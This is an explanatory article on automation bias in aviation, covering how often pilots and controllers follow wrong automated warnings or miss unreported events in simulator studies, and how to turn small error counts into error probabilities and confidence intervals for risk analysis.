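# How often pilots, drone operators and air traffic controllers follow wrong automation or miss what it fails to report

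## What is being measured when automation misleads an operator?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Much of the research on it concerns aviation, where computers monitor engines, calculate routes, warn of conflicts between aircraft and recommend what to do about faults. In this research, an automated aid is any system that alerts an operator, diagnoses a situation, recommends an action or carries one out. These aids are usually right, but the pilot, drone operator or air traffic controller has to notice when one is wrong. Since about 1990, researchers have studied how often operators notice by making an aid fail at a chosen moment in a simulator and counting the operators who make an error as a result.

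The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit automation with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues tested pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft in simulated flights and attributed certain errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut. In this case, the pilot accepts an automated message without checking the instruments that could confirm or refute it.

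Operators misled by automation can make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an automated directive or recommendation that is wrong, even though other available information contradicts it. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because of a fire warning when all the engine's other readings are normal. An omission error is failing to respond to an event because the automated aid did not report it. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude and the flight computer loads a different one. No alarm sounds, but a display in front of the crew shows the wrong altitude. If the crew let the aircraft fly to it, they make an omission error.

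An operator can make a commission error by never looking at the evidence that contradicts the automation, or by looking at it and discounting it. Skitka's definition in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this work, includes both. A count of engine shutdowns does not show which occurred.

Engineers who study human reliability use "omission" and "commission" more broadly. The handbook that Swain and Guttmann drafted in 1980 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines an error of omission as any failure to perform a task or a step of it. It defines an error of commission as any incorrect performance, including steps done out of order or at the wrong time and "extraneous" acts that nobody should have performed. Shutting down a healthy engine would be an extraneous act. Under these definitions, a technician who skips a line in a paper procedure makes an error of omission even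 when no automation is involved, so a rate for "errors of omission" from a nuclear power table is not comparable with a rate from the cockpit studies.

Related research covers "complacency", meaning poor monitoring of automation that the operator trusts. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. Researchers report omission errors under either name.

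### The probability that a risk analyst needs

The quantity of interest is the conditional error probability: the probability that the operator errs, given that the aid is wrong or silent on that occasion. Analysts write it P(operator errs | aid wrong), where the vertical bar means "given that". It is one of two factors in a simple product:

P(harmful error) = P(aid wrong) × P(operator errs | aid wrong)

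As a hypothetical example, if an aid issues a false directive on 1 flight in 10,000 and operators obey half of these directives, they obey one false directive in every 20,000 flights (0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005). Engineers can often estimate how frequently the aid issues false directives from failure records and equipment tests, but estimating how often operators obey them requires observing people.

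The product gives the frequency of errors, which is higher than the frequency of accidents. A crew that shuts down a healthy engine may restart it or land safely on the other one. The NRC handbook warns against equating an error with its consequences, and calls an error that happens to do no damage a "no-cost error". To get the frequency of accidents, an analyst also has to multiply by the probability that nobody recovers the situation in time.

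In human reliability analysis, which supplies such numbers to risk models, the general term is human error probability. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft NRC report, calculate it as the number of times a task fails divided by the number of times people perform it, for a given context. A conditional error probability is therefore a human error probability whose context includes an aid that is wrong or fails to report a problem. Nuclear regulators use these probabilities in plant risk assessments, and Kirwan and Gibson (2007), in *CARA*, proposed a tool for doing the same in air traffic management, where safety cases need comparable figures.

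Measured probabilities of human error have always been scarce. Swain and Guttmann admitted that most of the probabilities in their handbook were extrapolated from loosely related data or based on their own judgement. About four decades later, Xing and colleagues counted some fifty methods of human reliability analysis worldwide and still found that the lack of data weakened the estimates. This scarcity is a good reason to take the simulator counts seriously and to be careful about what each one measures.

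### How an experiment produces the number

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended the response. Of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, failed to report six that needed a response, and gave a wrong directive on the other six.

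Each of these twelve planted failures is an opportunity, meaning one occasion on which one operator or crew meets a wrong or silent aid. The number of opportunities is naturally the denominator of an error rate. The calculation excludes the 88 events on which the aid was right, so operators can have a high conditional error probability with an aid that does a great deal of good overall.

An operator can recognize that the aid is wrong only if the evidence against it stays visible. Skitka also told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not. Without that instruction, it would be debatable whether following the aid was a mistake, since a person who thinks the gauges are unreliable may sensibly trust an aid that is right nine times in ten. Real cockpits have no such guarantee, so studies with professional pilots have to rely on the pilots' training to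 establish which indications should prevail.

The error rate also depends on the scoring rule. Skitka scored an omission error only if the student made no response at all. Pressing the wrong button counted as a success because the student had at least noticed something. A stricter rule that required the right button could have raised the omission rate but not lowered it. For commission errors, she counted any response that matched the false directive.

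Time limits also affect what counts as a miss. A gauge in the red zone returned to a safe value after ten seconds if nobody pressed anything, so a student who would have looked at it in the eleventh second was recorded as having missed it. Xing and colleagues separate mistakes from running out of time by modeling the probability of failure as 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>), where P<sub>c</sub> is the probability that someone with enough time makes a mistake and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available. A simulator count with a short response window usually mixes both kinds of failure.

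An error rate also depends on the denominator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the error rate of the students who received false prompts as about 65%. This is a percentage of opportunities for error, not of students. Skitka's distribution of scores covers 39 students with six false directives each, and it works out at 153 errors in 234 opportunities, or 65%. Of the 39 students, 38 (97%) obeyed at least one false directive, and nine (23%) obeyed all six. Only the 65% figure estimates the chance of an error on a given occasion, so it is the one that belongs in the risk product.

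Two pilots who share a cockpit usually produce one response between them. If ten such crews each get one false warning, that counts as ten opportunities to be misled, although twenty people took part.

### What a small count can support

Many aviation experiments include far fewer occasions than Skitka's because airline pilots and full simulators are expensive. A percentage based on so few occasions is hard to interpret without an interval around it. A 95% interval is the range of true error rates compatible with the observed count, and the exact binomial method calculates both ends directly from the probabilities of the possible counts.

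Suppose, as an invented example, that three pilots out of four obey a false warning, an observed rate of 75%. The interval for the true rate, p, runs from about 19% to about 99%. The lower limit is the value of p at which the chance of three or more errors in four is only 2.5%. That chance is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which equals 0.025 when p is about 0.19. The upper limit is the value at which the chance of three or fewer errors is only 2.5%. That chance is 1 − p⁴, since it covers every result except four errors, and it equals 0.025 when p is about 0.99. With the invented aid that misleads on 1 flight in 10,000, pilots could obey false directives on anywhere from roughly 1 flight in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000.

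If the true error rate is p, the probability that all n operators err is p to the power n. When all of them do err, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is 0.025 to the power 1/n, and the upper limit is 100%. The lower limit is about 40% for four errors out of four, 69% for ten out of ten and 83% for twenty out of twenty. A report that "every pilot" obeyed a false warning may therefore be compatible with a true rate well under a half. When nobody errs, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is one minus 0.025 to the power 1/n, so four pilots without an error are compatible with a true rate as high as 60%.

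This interval accounts for chance variation in who took part and how they behaved that day, but not for differences between a simulator and an aircraft or between students and pilots.

### One failure per pilot or many

The exact method also assumes that the opportunities are independent and have the same probability of error. That is a reasonable approximation when each pilot faces one failure, but usually not when each faces six, because some people check habitually and others hardly check at all.

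Skitka's commission errors cluster by student. If all 39 students had the same 65% chance of obeying each false directive, about three would have obeyed all six and about four would have obeyed two or fewer. Instead, nine obeyed all six and ten obeyed two or fewer. An exact interval that treats the 234 opportunities as independent runs from about 59% to 71%. Treating each student's error rate as a single observation gives about 56% to 75%. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty, because six events from one student provide more information than one event but much less than events from six different students.

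The two designs also test operators who have different expectations of the aid. A pilot who meets a single false warning after years with a reliable aid is facing a first failure, meaning the first error by an aid that has so far been right. By the fourth or fifth planted failure, the same pilot has learned that this aid misleads and may well have begun to check it. Skitka's students were explicitly warned beforehand and met twelve failures in about an hour. Afterwards, they rated the aid's reliability in announcing events at about 81% on average, when the true figure was 94%. They still obeyed most of its false directives, even though they underestimated its reliability. An average over six events does not show how a person with no such warning would have responded to the first failure.

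However, testing each pilot on a single event does not show how pilots would respond to other events. If all the pilots in a study get the same false warning, the result depends on how urgent that warning looked and how easy the contradicting instruments were to read. The result of a study with several kinds of failure depends less on the details of any one. For an operation in which the aid almost never fails, the single-event design is closer to what a risk analyst wants, but it yields the least data.

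### Why the comparison group matters

People also miss events when they have no automation. If operators overlook 40% of the events that an aid fails to report, the aid may be responsible for nearly all of those misses or hardly any, depending on how many similar operators would overlook unaided. The no-aid baseline is the error rate on the same events among operators without the aid. Skitka obtained one by giving the other 40 students the same tasks and events with no aid. They missed very few of the six events that the aid failed to report to the group that had it.

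A risk model can use the raw conditional error probability without knowing what causes the errors. Estimating how much of the error the automation causes, or what would change if it were removed, requires the baseline error rate without it. Xing and colleagues make a similar comparison for other influences on performance, such as noise or time pressure. They divide the error rate with the influence present by the rate without it, and use the ratio as a weight.

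Commission errors cannot be compared as directly with unaided performance, because operators without the aid receive no directive from it to follow. Skitka therefore reported her commission rate as a description, with no matching rate for the unaided group. A researcher who wants a comparison has to create one, for example by giving another group of pilots the same misleading situation with a paper checklist instead of the automated one. The result then depends on the chosen alternative, so two studies can find different effects of automation even if the pilots with the aid behave identically in both.

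## How often do pilots act on a false fire warning or a misleading checklist?

Around 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center compared electronic checklists with paper ones in a flight simulator (Degani and Palmer, 1991, *Electronic checklists*). Twelve crews from one major airline each flew a routine four-leg short-haul trip with one of three checklists. The first, the control, was an ordinary paper list. The second, called "manual-sensed", was electronic but still required the crew to acknowledge each completed item by hand. The third, "automatic-sensed", marked completed items by itself and needed no acknowledgement, so the crew had less reason to look at the system each item referred to.

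*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports what happened when the simulation included an engine shutdown. Skitka later based a written scenario on this event. In her scenario, which involves a similar choice, a pilot with two engines must decide which is more badly damaged. The automated monitoring points to one engine and the traditional instruments point to the other. A pilot who follows the automation shuts down the better engine and continues on the worse one.

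Later writers, including Parasuraman and Manzey in their review, report that 75% of the crews with the automatic-sensed checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of the crews with a paper checklist. Aviation Today reported the same percentages but wrote only that the crews "shut down an engine". The difference in wording matters because shutting down one of two damaged engines can be the right response. Skitka's version supports the reading that the error was choosing the wrong engine. The two percentages also leave out the crews with the manual-sensed checklist, whose result would help show whether the electronic display or the automatic marking of items caused the difference.

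### Three crews out of four

The percentages usually appear without counts, but the likely counts can be worked out. In a group of twelve or fewer, a result of 25% or 75% is possible only if the group has four, eight or twelve members. If all twelve crews met the engine problem once, and each used one of the three checklists, there must have been four crews per checklist. The famous contrast between 75% and 25% would then be three crews out of four against one out of four.

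The 95% interval is again about 19% to 99% for three out of four crews, and about 1% to 81% for one out of four. If one crew had decided differently, either figure would have changed by 25 percentage points.

The comparison between the two groups is just as uncertain. Suppose the type of checklist made no difference, and four of these eight crews would have chosen the wrong engine whichever list they had. Random assignment would still put at least three of those four in the automatic-sensed group 24% of the time (in 17 of 70 possible assignments). If the experiment had used 36 crews, twelve per checklist, and found the same percentages, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

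So the result is compatible with a large effect of the automatic checklist or with none. It is a reasonable basis for suspecting a problem, but not for using 75% as an error probability in a risk analysis.

It is also unclear how far automation was the cause. At least one crew with a paper checklist seems to have made the same mistake. Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who carried out the procedure from memory with crews who worked from the checklist, and concluded that both working from memory and relying on the checklist's picture of the system discourage crews from gathering information. If that is right, the problem arises when a procedure becomes so automatic that nobody needs to look at the engine, which can also happen to a well-drilled crew with no computer. Twelve crews are too few to separate the two influences.

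### A fire message that nothing confirmed

The best-known false alarm in this research comes from *Automation Bias*, the 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues. Airline pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. These included an EICAS, or engine indicating and crew alerting system, which shows engine data and warning messages. The researchers programmed it to announce an engine fire when there was none, and the engine's other readings stayed normal. (The same flights included events that the automation failed to report.)

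The result is usually summarized as every pilot shutting the engine down, but Aviation Today wrote "virtually all" and did not give the number of pilots. If every pilot shut it down, the lower limit of the confidence interval is 74% for 12 pilots and 86% for 24. With 20 pilots, one exception would lower it from 83% to 75%. On any of these assumptions, the result implies that most pilots like these would have shut down the engine in that scenario, which makes it much firmer than the checklist result.

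Ignorance probably doesn't explain the shutdowns. According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded the pilots during flight preparation that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. After shutting down the engine on an EICAS message alone, the same pilots wrote in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. They said it would be safer not to shut down the engine unless there were further signs.

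In the debriefing, about 67% of the pilots remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. The researchers called this "phantom memory". As with the shutdowns, the uncertainty depends on the number of pilots. If 14 out of 21 had such a memory, for example, the confidence interval would run from 43% to 85%. Phantom memory also occurred when two-person crews flew the event.

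Many of the pilots who shut down the engine seem to have believed that other signs had confirmed the fire message. This phantom memory counts against the charitable explanation that they knowingly took a risk on an unconfirmed message, since they should then have remembered that it was unconfirmed. A real fire usually comes with several signs, so a pilot who accepts that there is a fire may remember signs that were expected but absent.

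But the pilots gave these reports after the flight, when they had to explain a decision they might have come to doubt. The false memory may have formed in the seconds after the message or during the debriefing. If it formed during the debriefing, it is weak evidence of why they shut down the engine. The reports also don't show whether the pilots glanced at the other indicators and misread them or didn't look at all.

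The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. If every pilot shut down the engine, the difference in errors must have come from other events in the flights. The finding is therefore weak evidence that a more conscientious pilot would not have acted on the false fire message.

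### Was it a mistake to obey?

Pilots find out only afterwards that a fire warning was false. When it goes off, they know that an engine fire can be catastrophic and that fire warnings should usually be taken seriously, so they may reasonably decide to shut down the engine before confirming the fire. If so, researchers count the shutdown as an error, but it doesn't show a bias.

One way to test this is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the engine is on fire, given everything the pilot has seen. Let F be the loss from leaving a burning engine running, and S the loss from shutting down a healthy one. Shutting down is the better choice when

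p × F > (1 − p) × S

which is the same as p > S / (S + F). If the first loss is 99 times as large as the second, the pilot should shut down the engine whenever the chance of a fire is above 1%.

With a threshold that low, obeying the message looks sensible, but the five other indicators can change that. Suppose, for illustration, that nine fire messages in ten are true, that each of the other indicators stays dark in one real fire out of ten, and that all of them stay dark when there is no fire. If the indicators fail independently, the chance that all five stay dark in a real fire is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A pilot who saw the message and five dark indicators should then put the probability of a fire at about 0.009%, far below the threshold. But if all five depend on the same sensor, they fail together, and five dark indicators are no stronger evidence against a fire than one. The probability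 of a fire is then about 47%, and the pilot should shut the engine down.

A lot therefore depends on how the indicators are connected and what pilots know about this. The pilots' own answers are the best evidence we have. They knew the aircraft type and the likely consequences, and they judged that an unconfirmed message did not justify a shutdown, so by their own standard they made a mistake. But they answered in a calm setting, and people often endorse a cautious rule on a questionnaire that they would not follow with a fire message in front of them.

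Deciding to shut down an engine is separate from deciding not to check first. Looking at a few indicators takes seconds. If that delay adds little risk and the indicators could change the decision, even a pilot inclined to believe the message should look first. A pilot can also pull the thrust lever back to idle, which reduces the engine's power but keeps it available during the checks. The case for an immediate shutdown is therefore strongest when a few seconds matter and a needless shutdown would do little harm. That harm depends partly on the aircraft, since a four-engined 747 that loses one engine has three left, while a twin has one.

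The reminder before the flight and the questions afterwards addressed whether pilots knew what evidence to look for, but did not establish whether they thought they had time to look for it. To find out, an experimenter would have to record where the pilots looked and how long they waited, and vary the urgency of the warning or the consequences of a shutdown.

### Computer or gauges, people tend to act

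Skitka varied some of these things in three written scenarios, using students who had no aircraft to control and no time pressure. The first was the engine scenario described above, in which the computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. She gave 70 students 18 versions of it, which differed in how reliable the computer was, how reliable the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

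The students showed no overall preference for the computer. Their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. But individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which correspond to following the computer in six and 12 of the 18 versions, respectively.

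Skitka concluded that commission errors probably happen because people fail to check other information, since her students did not discount the gauges when they were shown the readings. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The scenario told students exactly how reliable each source was, which a pilot never knows, and gave them the readings so they did not have to look for them. Pilots in a real cockpit might still discount a gauge when they have to judge its reliability for themselves.

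The other two scenarios are more relevant to the false fire message. In the engine scenario, both sources implied that the pilot should shut down an engine. In the 1998 simulation, the automation indicated that the pilot should act, while the normal readings indicated no need to. The pilots who obeyed may have been favouring either the automation or action itself. To separate these two explanations, Skitka wrote some scenarios in which the computer indicated a need for action and others in which the gauges did.

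In one study, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half of them, the computer warned that the core was overheating while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed overheating and the computer didn't. The source of the alarm made almost no difference, as students shut down the reactor in about 68% of their choices when the computer raised it (average score +0.36) and about 69% when the gauges did (−0.38). They preferred shutting down more strongly when they read that an overheated core could release harmful radioactivity.

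A scenario about a car gave a similar result with 69 students. In a safe neighbourhood, they tended to stop the car if either the computer or the gauges indicated engine trouble, but this tendency disappeared when the neighbourhood was dangerous.

Skitka describes the preference for action as a bias, and treats following the more reliable source as the rational choice. That standard works only if the two mistakes are equally bad. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports overheating, gauges that are right 90% of the time show none, and the two err independently. If the chance of overheating was 50% beforehand, the odds of it are now (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.44 to 1, which is a probability of 31%. A supervisor who thinks a missed overheating is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown should shut down the reactor, even though the more reliable source shows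 no problem. The students who acted more readily when radioactivity was at stake may have been reasoning well.

The shutdowns in the 1998 study therefore can't all be attributed to trust in computers. Pilots might also have shut down the engine if an old-fashioned fire light had come on by itself. Making pilots more sceptical of automation may therefore not reduce these errors as much as hoped.

### False warnings in later simulators

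Security researchers concerned that attackers could send false signals to aircraft have run more recent experiments on false cockpit information, but not all of these experiments produce usable rates. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), student pilots flew with false satellite positions, and one analyst recorded whether each student took actions such as starting an engine-failure procedure for a navigation problem. The paper presents these records as exploratory descriptions, not validated measures of bias.

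For *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) recruited 30 pilots with a current or recent qualification on the Airbus A320. Each flew separately, with an experimenter acting as a limited co-pilot. In one scenario, the ground proximity warning system sounded its "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up" alarm about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. Twenty of the 30 pilots (67%, confidence interval 47% to 83%) abandoned the landing and climbed away, while the other ten landed.

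When the alarm sounded again on a second approach, only one of the 20 pilots climbed away (5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 25%). Eight landed and 11 switched the system off. This is an unusually clear example of pilots responding differently to a first failure and a repeated one. The average over the two approaches, 21 out of 50 (42%), would hide that difference.

Two features of the experiment probably lowered the first figure. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, though not what kind to expect or when, and the visibility was good enough to see where they were. Three pilots said afterwards that next time they would respond differently and go around. If all three were among those who landed, as their comments suggest, the count would become 23 out of 30, or 77%.

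The 20 climbs are hard to call commission errors in the same sense as the engine shutdowns. Pilots learn to obey the terrain alarm. Below 1,000 feet they may disregard it if they are certain of their position, but climbing away is the safe choice if they are in doubt. It is also cheap. Smith and colleagues estimated the extra fuel for a Boeing 737 at about $77 for the missed approach and $139 for the second approach. Because hitting the ground could be far worse than wasting that fuel, a pilot would be right to obey even if the alarm were almost certainly false. Shutting down a healthy engine, by contrast, leaves the crew without an engine they may need later.

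In another scenario, the collision avoidance system gave pilots false instructions to climb or descend to avoid aircraft that did not exist. Pilots are required to follow these instructions. By the end of the flight, 26 of the 30 pilots had switched the system to traffic alerts only or to standby. Those who switched it to traffic alerts only had first received an average of 4.5 false instructions. This average measures how long pilots tolerated the system and can't be converted into a probability of obeying each instruction.

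A third scenario shifted the radio beam that guides aircraft down, so that it led to a point too far along the runway. No alarm sounded, but pilots could detect the problem from the height readings and the lights beside the runway. Twenty-six pilots broke off their first approach, at an average height of 930 feet, and the other four landed by eye. Most had therefore followed the false beam for part of the descent before rejecting it, and whether that counts as an error depends on how the experimenter defines one.

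Of the four pilots who left the collision avoidance system fully on, one did not know about the option to turn it down. The other three suspected that the instructions were false but decided to keep following them because they thought reducing the protection was riskier. Counting only whether pilots followed the instructions would group these three with pilots who never questioned the system.

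## How often do pilots follow a wrong recommendation from a decision aid?

A fire warning or a terrain alarm calls for one standard response. Other aids help pilots choose between several responses, by diagnosing the problem or recommending what to do about it. If such an aid is wrong, a pilot who rightly decides to act can still do the wrong thing. Researchers have tested this on two tasks. In one, pilots had ice on the aircraft during an approach and little time to respond. In the other, they could compare alternatives before choosing a new route around thunderstorms.

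### Why the position of the ice matters

An aircraft stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and much of the lift disappears. Ice on the wing makes this happen at a shallower angle, and therefore at a higher speed. The pilot should lower the nose to reduce the angle and add power to regain speed.

Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The tailplane normally pushes the tail down, which keeps the nose up. When it stalls, that push weakens and the nose drops. Extending the flaps for landing makes a stall more likely because the tailplane then has to push harder. The pilot should pull the nose up and raise the flaps, and in some aircraft also reduce power. Lowering the nose and adding power, which would rescue an aircraft with an iced wing, can make a tailplane stall worse.

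Pilots may not know which surface has ice on it. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) sent questionnaires to 6,407 regional airline pilots. Of the 386 who replied, who may not be typical, 93% relied mainly on looking for ice. This method can't reveal ice on a tailplane that is out of sight from the cockpit. The researchers were developing a system to detect ice from its effect on how the aircraft flies and inform the pilot or recommend a response.

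### Stalls with right and wrong information

In an experiment published in 2001, Nadine Sarter and B. O. Schroeder tested two versions of a decision aid for icing with 27 commercial pilots, randomly assigned to three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Another had a command display, which showed what to do about it. The third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The information on the displays was right 70% of the time.

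The results below include early buffets, the shaking that can come before a stall.

| Information available to the pilot | Stalls | Early buffets |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30% | 21% |
| Accurate | 18% | 8% |
| Inaccurate | 89% | 74% |

Accurate information reduced the stall rate by 12 percentage points and the rate of early buffets by 13. Inaccurate information raised the stall rate by 59 points and the rate of early buffets by 53.

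The percentages come without counts, but they are probably based on 72 approaches with ice and inaccurate information. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rate with inaccurate information as 88.89%, which fits 64 stalls in 72 approaches, and 53 buffets in 72 fits the 74% buffet rate. There would be 72 such approaches if the aid was wrong on four of the 16 approaches with ice for each of the 18 pilots who had it. Two more errors on approaches without ice would make it right on 14 of 20 approaches, which is the stated 70%. However, if all six errors fell on approaches with ice, there would be 108 such approaches, and 96 stalls and 80 buffets would give the same percentages.

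For 64 stalls in 72 approaches, the 95% interval is 79% to 95%. It would be wider if the stalls clustered by pilot. In the extreme case, where each pilot stalled either every time the aid was wrong or never, the 72 approaches would count as only 18 observations, one per pilot. The interval for 16 stalls out of 18 is 65% to 99%, and even 65% is more than twice the stall rate without an aid.

The 30.00% stall rate reported without an aid seems to include approaches without ice, where a stall was unlikely. Nine pilots flew 180 approaches, 144 of them with ice. No whole number of stalls in 144 gives 30.00%, but 54 stalls in 180 is exactly 30%. If all 54 stalls happened on approaches with ice, the rate for those approaches was 37.5%, and inaccurate information would have added about 51 percentage points, not 59.

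### From stalls to advice followed

A stall doesn't directly show whether the pilot followed the aid. Some pilots would have stalled anyway. Others may have followed wrong advice but changed their response in time to avoid a stall.

The stall rate can still give a rough estimate. Let c be the probability that a pilot follows wrong advice, s the probability of a stall after following it, and u the probability of a stall after ignoring it. Then

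0.889 = c × s + (1 − c) × u

and so c = (0.889 − u) / (s − u).

If following the wrong advice always causes a stall, and pilots who ignore it stall as often as pilots with no aid (30%), then c, the share of pilots who followed the advice, is (0.889 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 84%. If following it causes a stall only 95% of the time, c rises to 91%, because more pilots must have followed it to produce the same number of stalls. But pilots who ignored the advice may have lost time considering it. If they stalled 60% of the time, and following the advice always caused a stall, c would be 72%. The experiment therefore suggests that pilots followed most of the wrong advice, though the 89% stall rate doesn't directly measure how often they did.

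With the status display, following a wrong recommendation means accepting a wrong diagnosis, such as ice on the wing. The pilot still has to choose a response, and may choose the correct one for that diagnosis. The command display leaves out that step. Inaccurate information did more harm with the command display than with the status display, and it also did more harm when pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition.

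Showing pilots a diagnosis and letting them choose the response did little to protect them when the diagnosis was wrong. If the 89% combines two equally large groups, neither group's stall rate can have been below 78%, because the other's can't exceed 100%. Even at 78%, pilots with wrong information on the status display would have stalled more than twice as often as pilots without an aid.

It is also debatable whether the pilots were unreasonable to follow the aid. The shaking gave them some evidence against it, since an iced wing tends to shake the airframe and an iced tailplane tends to shake the controls. But the survey found gaps and misconceptions in pilots' understanding of icing, so some may not have recognised the difference. A pilot who can't diagnose icing better than the aid has good reason to follow it, even knowing it is sometimes wrong.

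### When is an unreliable aid better than none?

The same results show how reliable the aid would have to be to reduce stalls overall. If the information is right with probability r, the overall stall rate is

r × 18.1% + (1 − r) × 88.9%

This equals the 30% baseline when r is about 0.83, so at that value the aid does as much harm as good. With the higher baseline of 37.5%, it breaks even at about 0.73. The version in the experiment was therefore close to the break-even point or below it.

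If pilots responded as they did in the experiment, an aid that was wrong on only 1 approach in 100 would give an overall stall rate of about 19%, well below either baseline. Pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more, but the stall rate when the aid was wrong was already 89%, so it couldn't rise much.

The experimenters chose the 70% reliability, so it doesn't predict how well a finished system would work. In computer simulations by Bragg and colleagues, a neural network estimated the severity of icing very accurately. Only 0.31% of its estimates were off by more than 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and one with a standard amount of ice. But much of this accuracy came from an idealised model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in practice. The network also didn't identify which surface had the ice. These tests therefore don't show how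 often such an aid would recommend the wrong response.

Bragg and colleagues recommend a command display for problems so urgent that an immediate response is worth the risk of a wrong one. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time to decide. A command display can be worth using even if the aid is not perfectly reliable, because pilots respond faster when the advice is right. For example, if a command display prevented five more stalls than a status display in every 100 approaches on which it was right, and caused 20 more in every 100 on which it was wrong, it would have to be right more than 80% of the time to be the better choice.

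### Showing pilots how confident the aid is

Knowing that an aid is right 70% of the time doesn't help a pilot recognize when it is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that continually updated the icing aid's current confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw the confidence display.

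The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

An invented example shows why this information can help. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time on half of all approaches and 50% of the time on the other half, or 70% overall. Without the aid, a pilot makes the correct diagnosis 60% of the time. A pilot who knows only the aid's average accuracy does best by always following it, and is right on 70% of approaches. If the display shows when the aid's accuracy is only 50%, the pilot can ignore it on those approaches and be right on 75% overall (half of 90% plus half of 60%).

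The improvement depends on the aid having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. If the display shows high confidence in a wrong recommendation, it could make that recommendation more persuasive. The pilot also needs a better alternative when the aid is unreliable. In the example, a pilot who could do no better than 50% unaided would gain nothing.

Some pilots in the better-informed group may have avoided a stall by rejecting wrong advice, and others by following it at first and then reversing their response. A risk analyst would want separate probabilities for these, because a successful reversal depends on having enough height and speed to recover. An aid could reduce stalls considerably without making pilots less likely to accept a wrong recommendation at first.

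The 2006 experiment did not reproduce the earlier difference between command and status displays. Its participants may have been more careful with direct recommendations because they were instructors or because they all had some information about the aid's reliability. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference. The evidence that status displays are safer therefore comes mainly from one experiment with nine pilots per display.

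### A poor route between thunderstorms

Pilots have more time when deciding where to fly. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots from eight major airlines to reroute flights that had run into bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program.

In the first version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated the time and fuel. In the second, they could also ask the computer to find a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. In the third, the computer recommended a route as soon as it detected a problem, though pilots could still ask for others or draw their own. All the pilots thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order.

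The third case was designed so that the program would recommend a poor route. The flight was going from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms along the way that reached as high as 43,000 feet, and the aircraft couldn't climb above 33,000. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it recommended an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Those storms could have grown and merged, so a western route was the better choice.

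| Version of the program | Chose the computer's good route in the first case | Chose the poor eastern route in the third case | Worked out routes in more than one direction in the third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot draws routes | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Computer finds routes on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer recommends automatically | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

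All ten pilots with the automatic version received the poor recommendation, and four accepted it. This gives a direct estimate of 40%, with an interval of 12% to 74%, for the probability that a pilot accepts a recommendation when it is poor. The estimate is for a first failure, since the program's recommendations in the first two cases had been sound.

The three out of ten in the second group is harder to interpret because some of the ten may not have received the bad advice. The computer proposed the eastern route only to pilots who asked it to avoid all turbulence and rain. If they allowed light turbulence and rain, it proposed a western route. The acceptance rate among pilots who received the bad advice may therefore have been higher than 30%.

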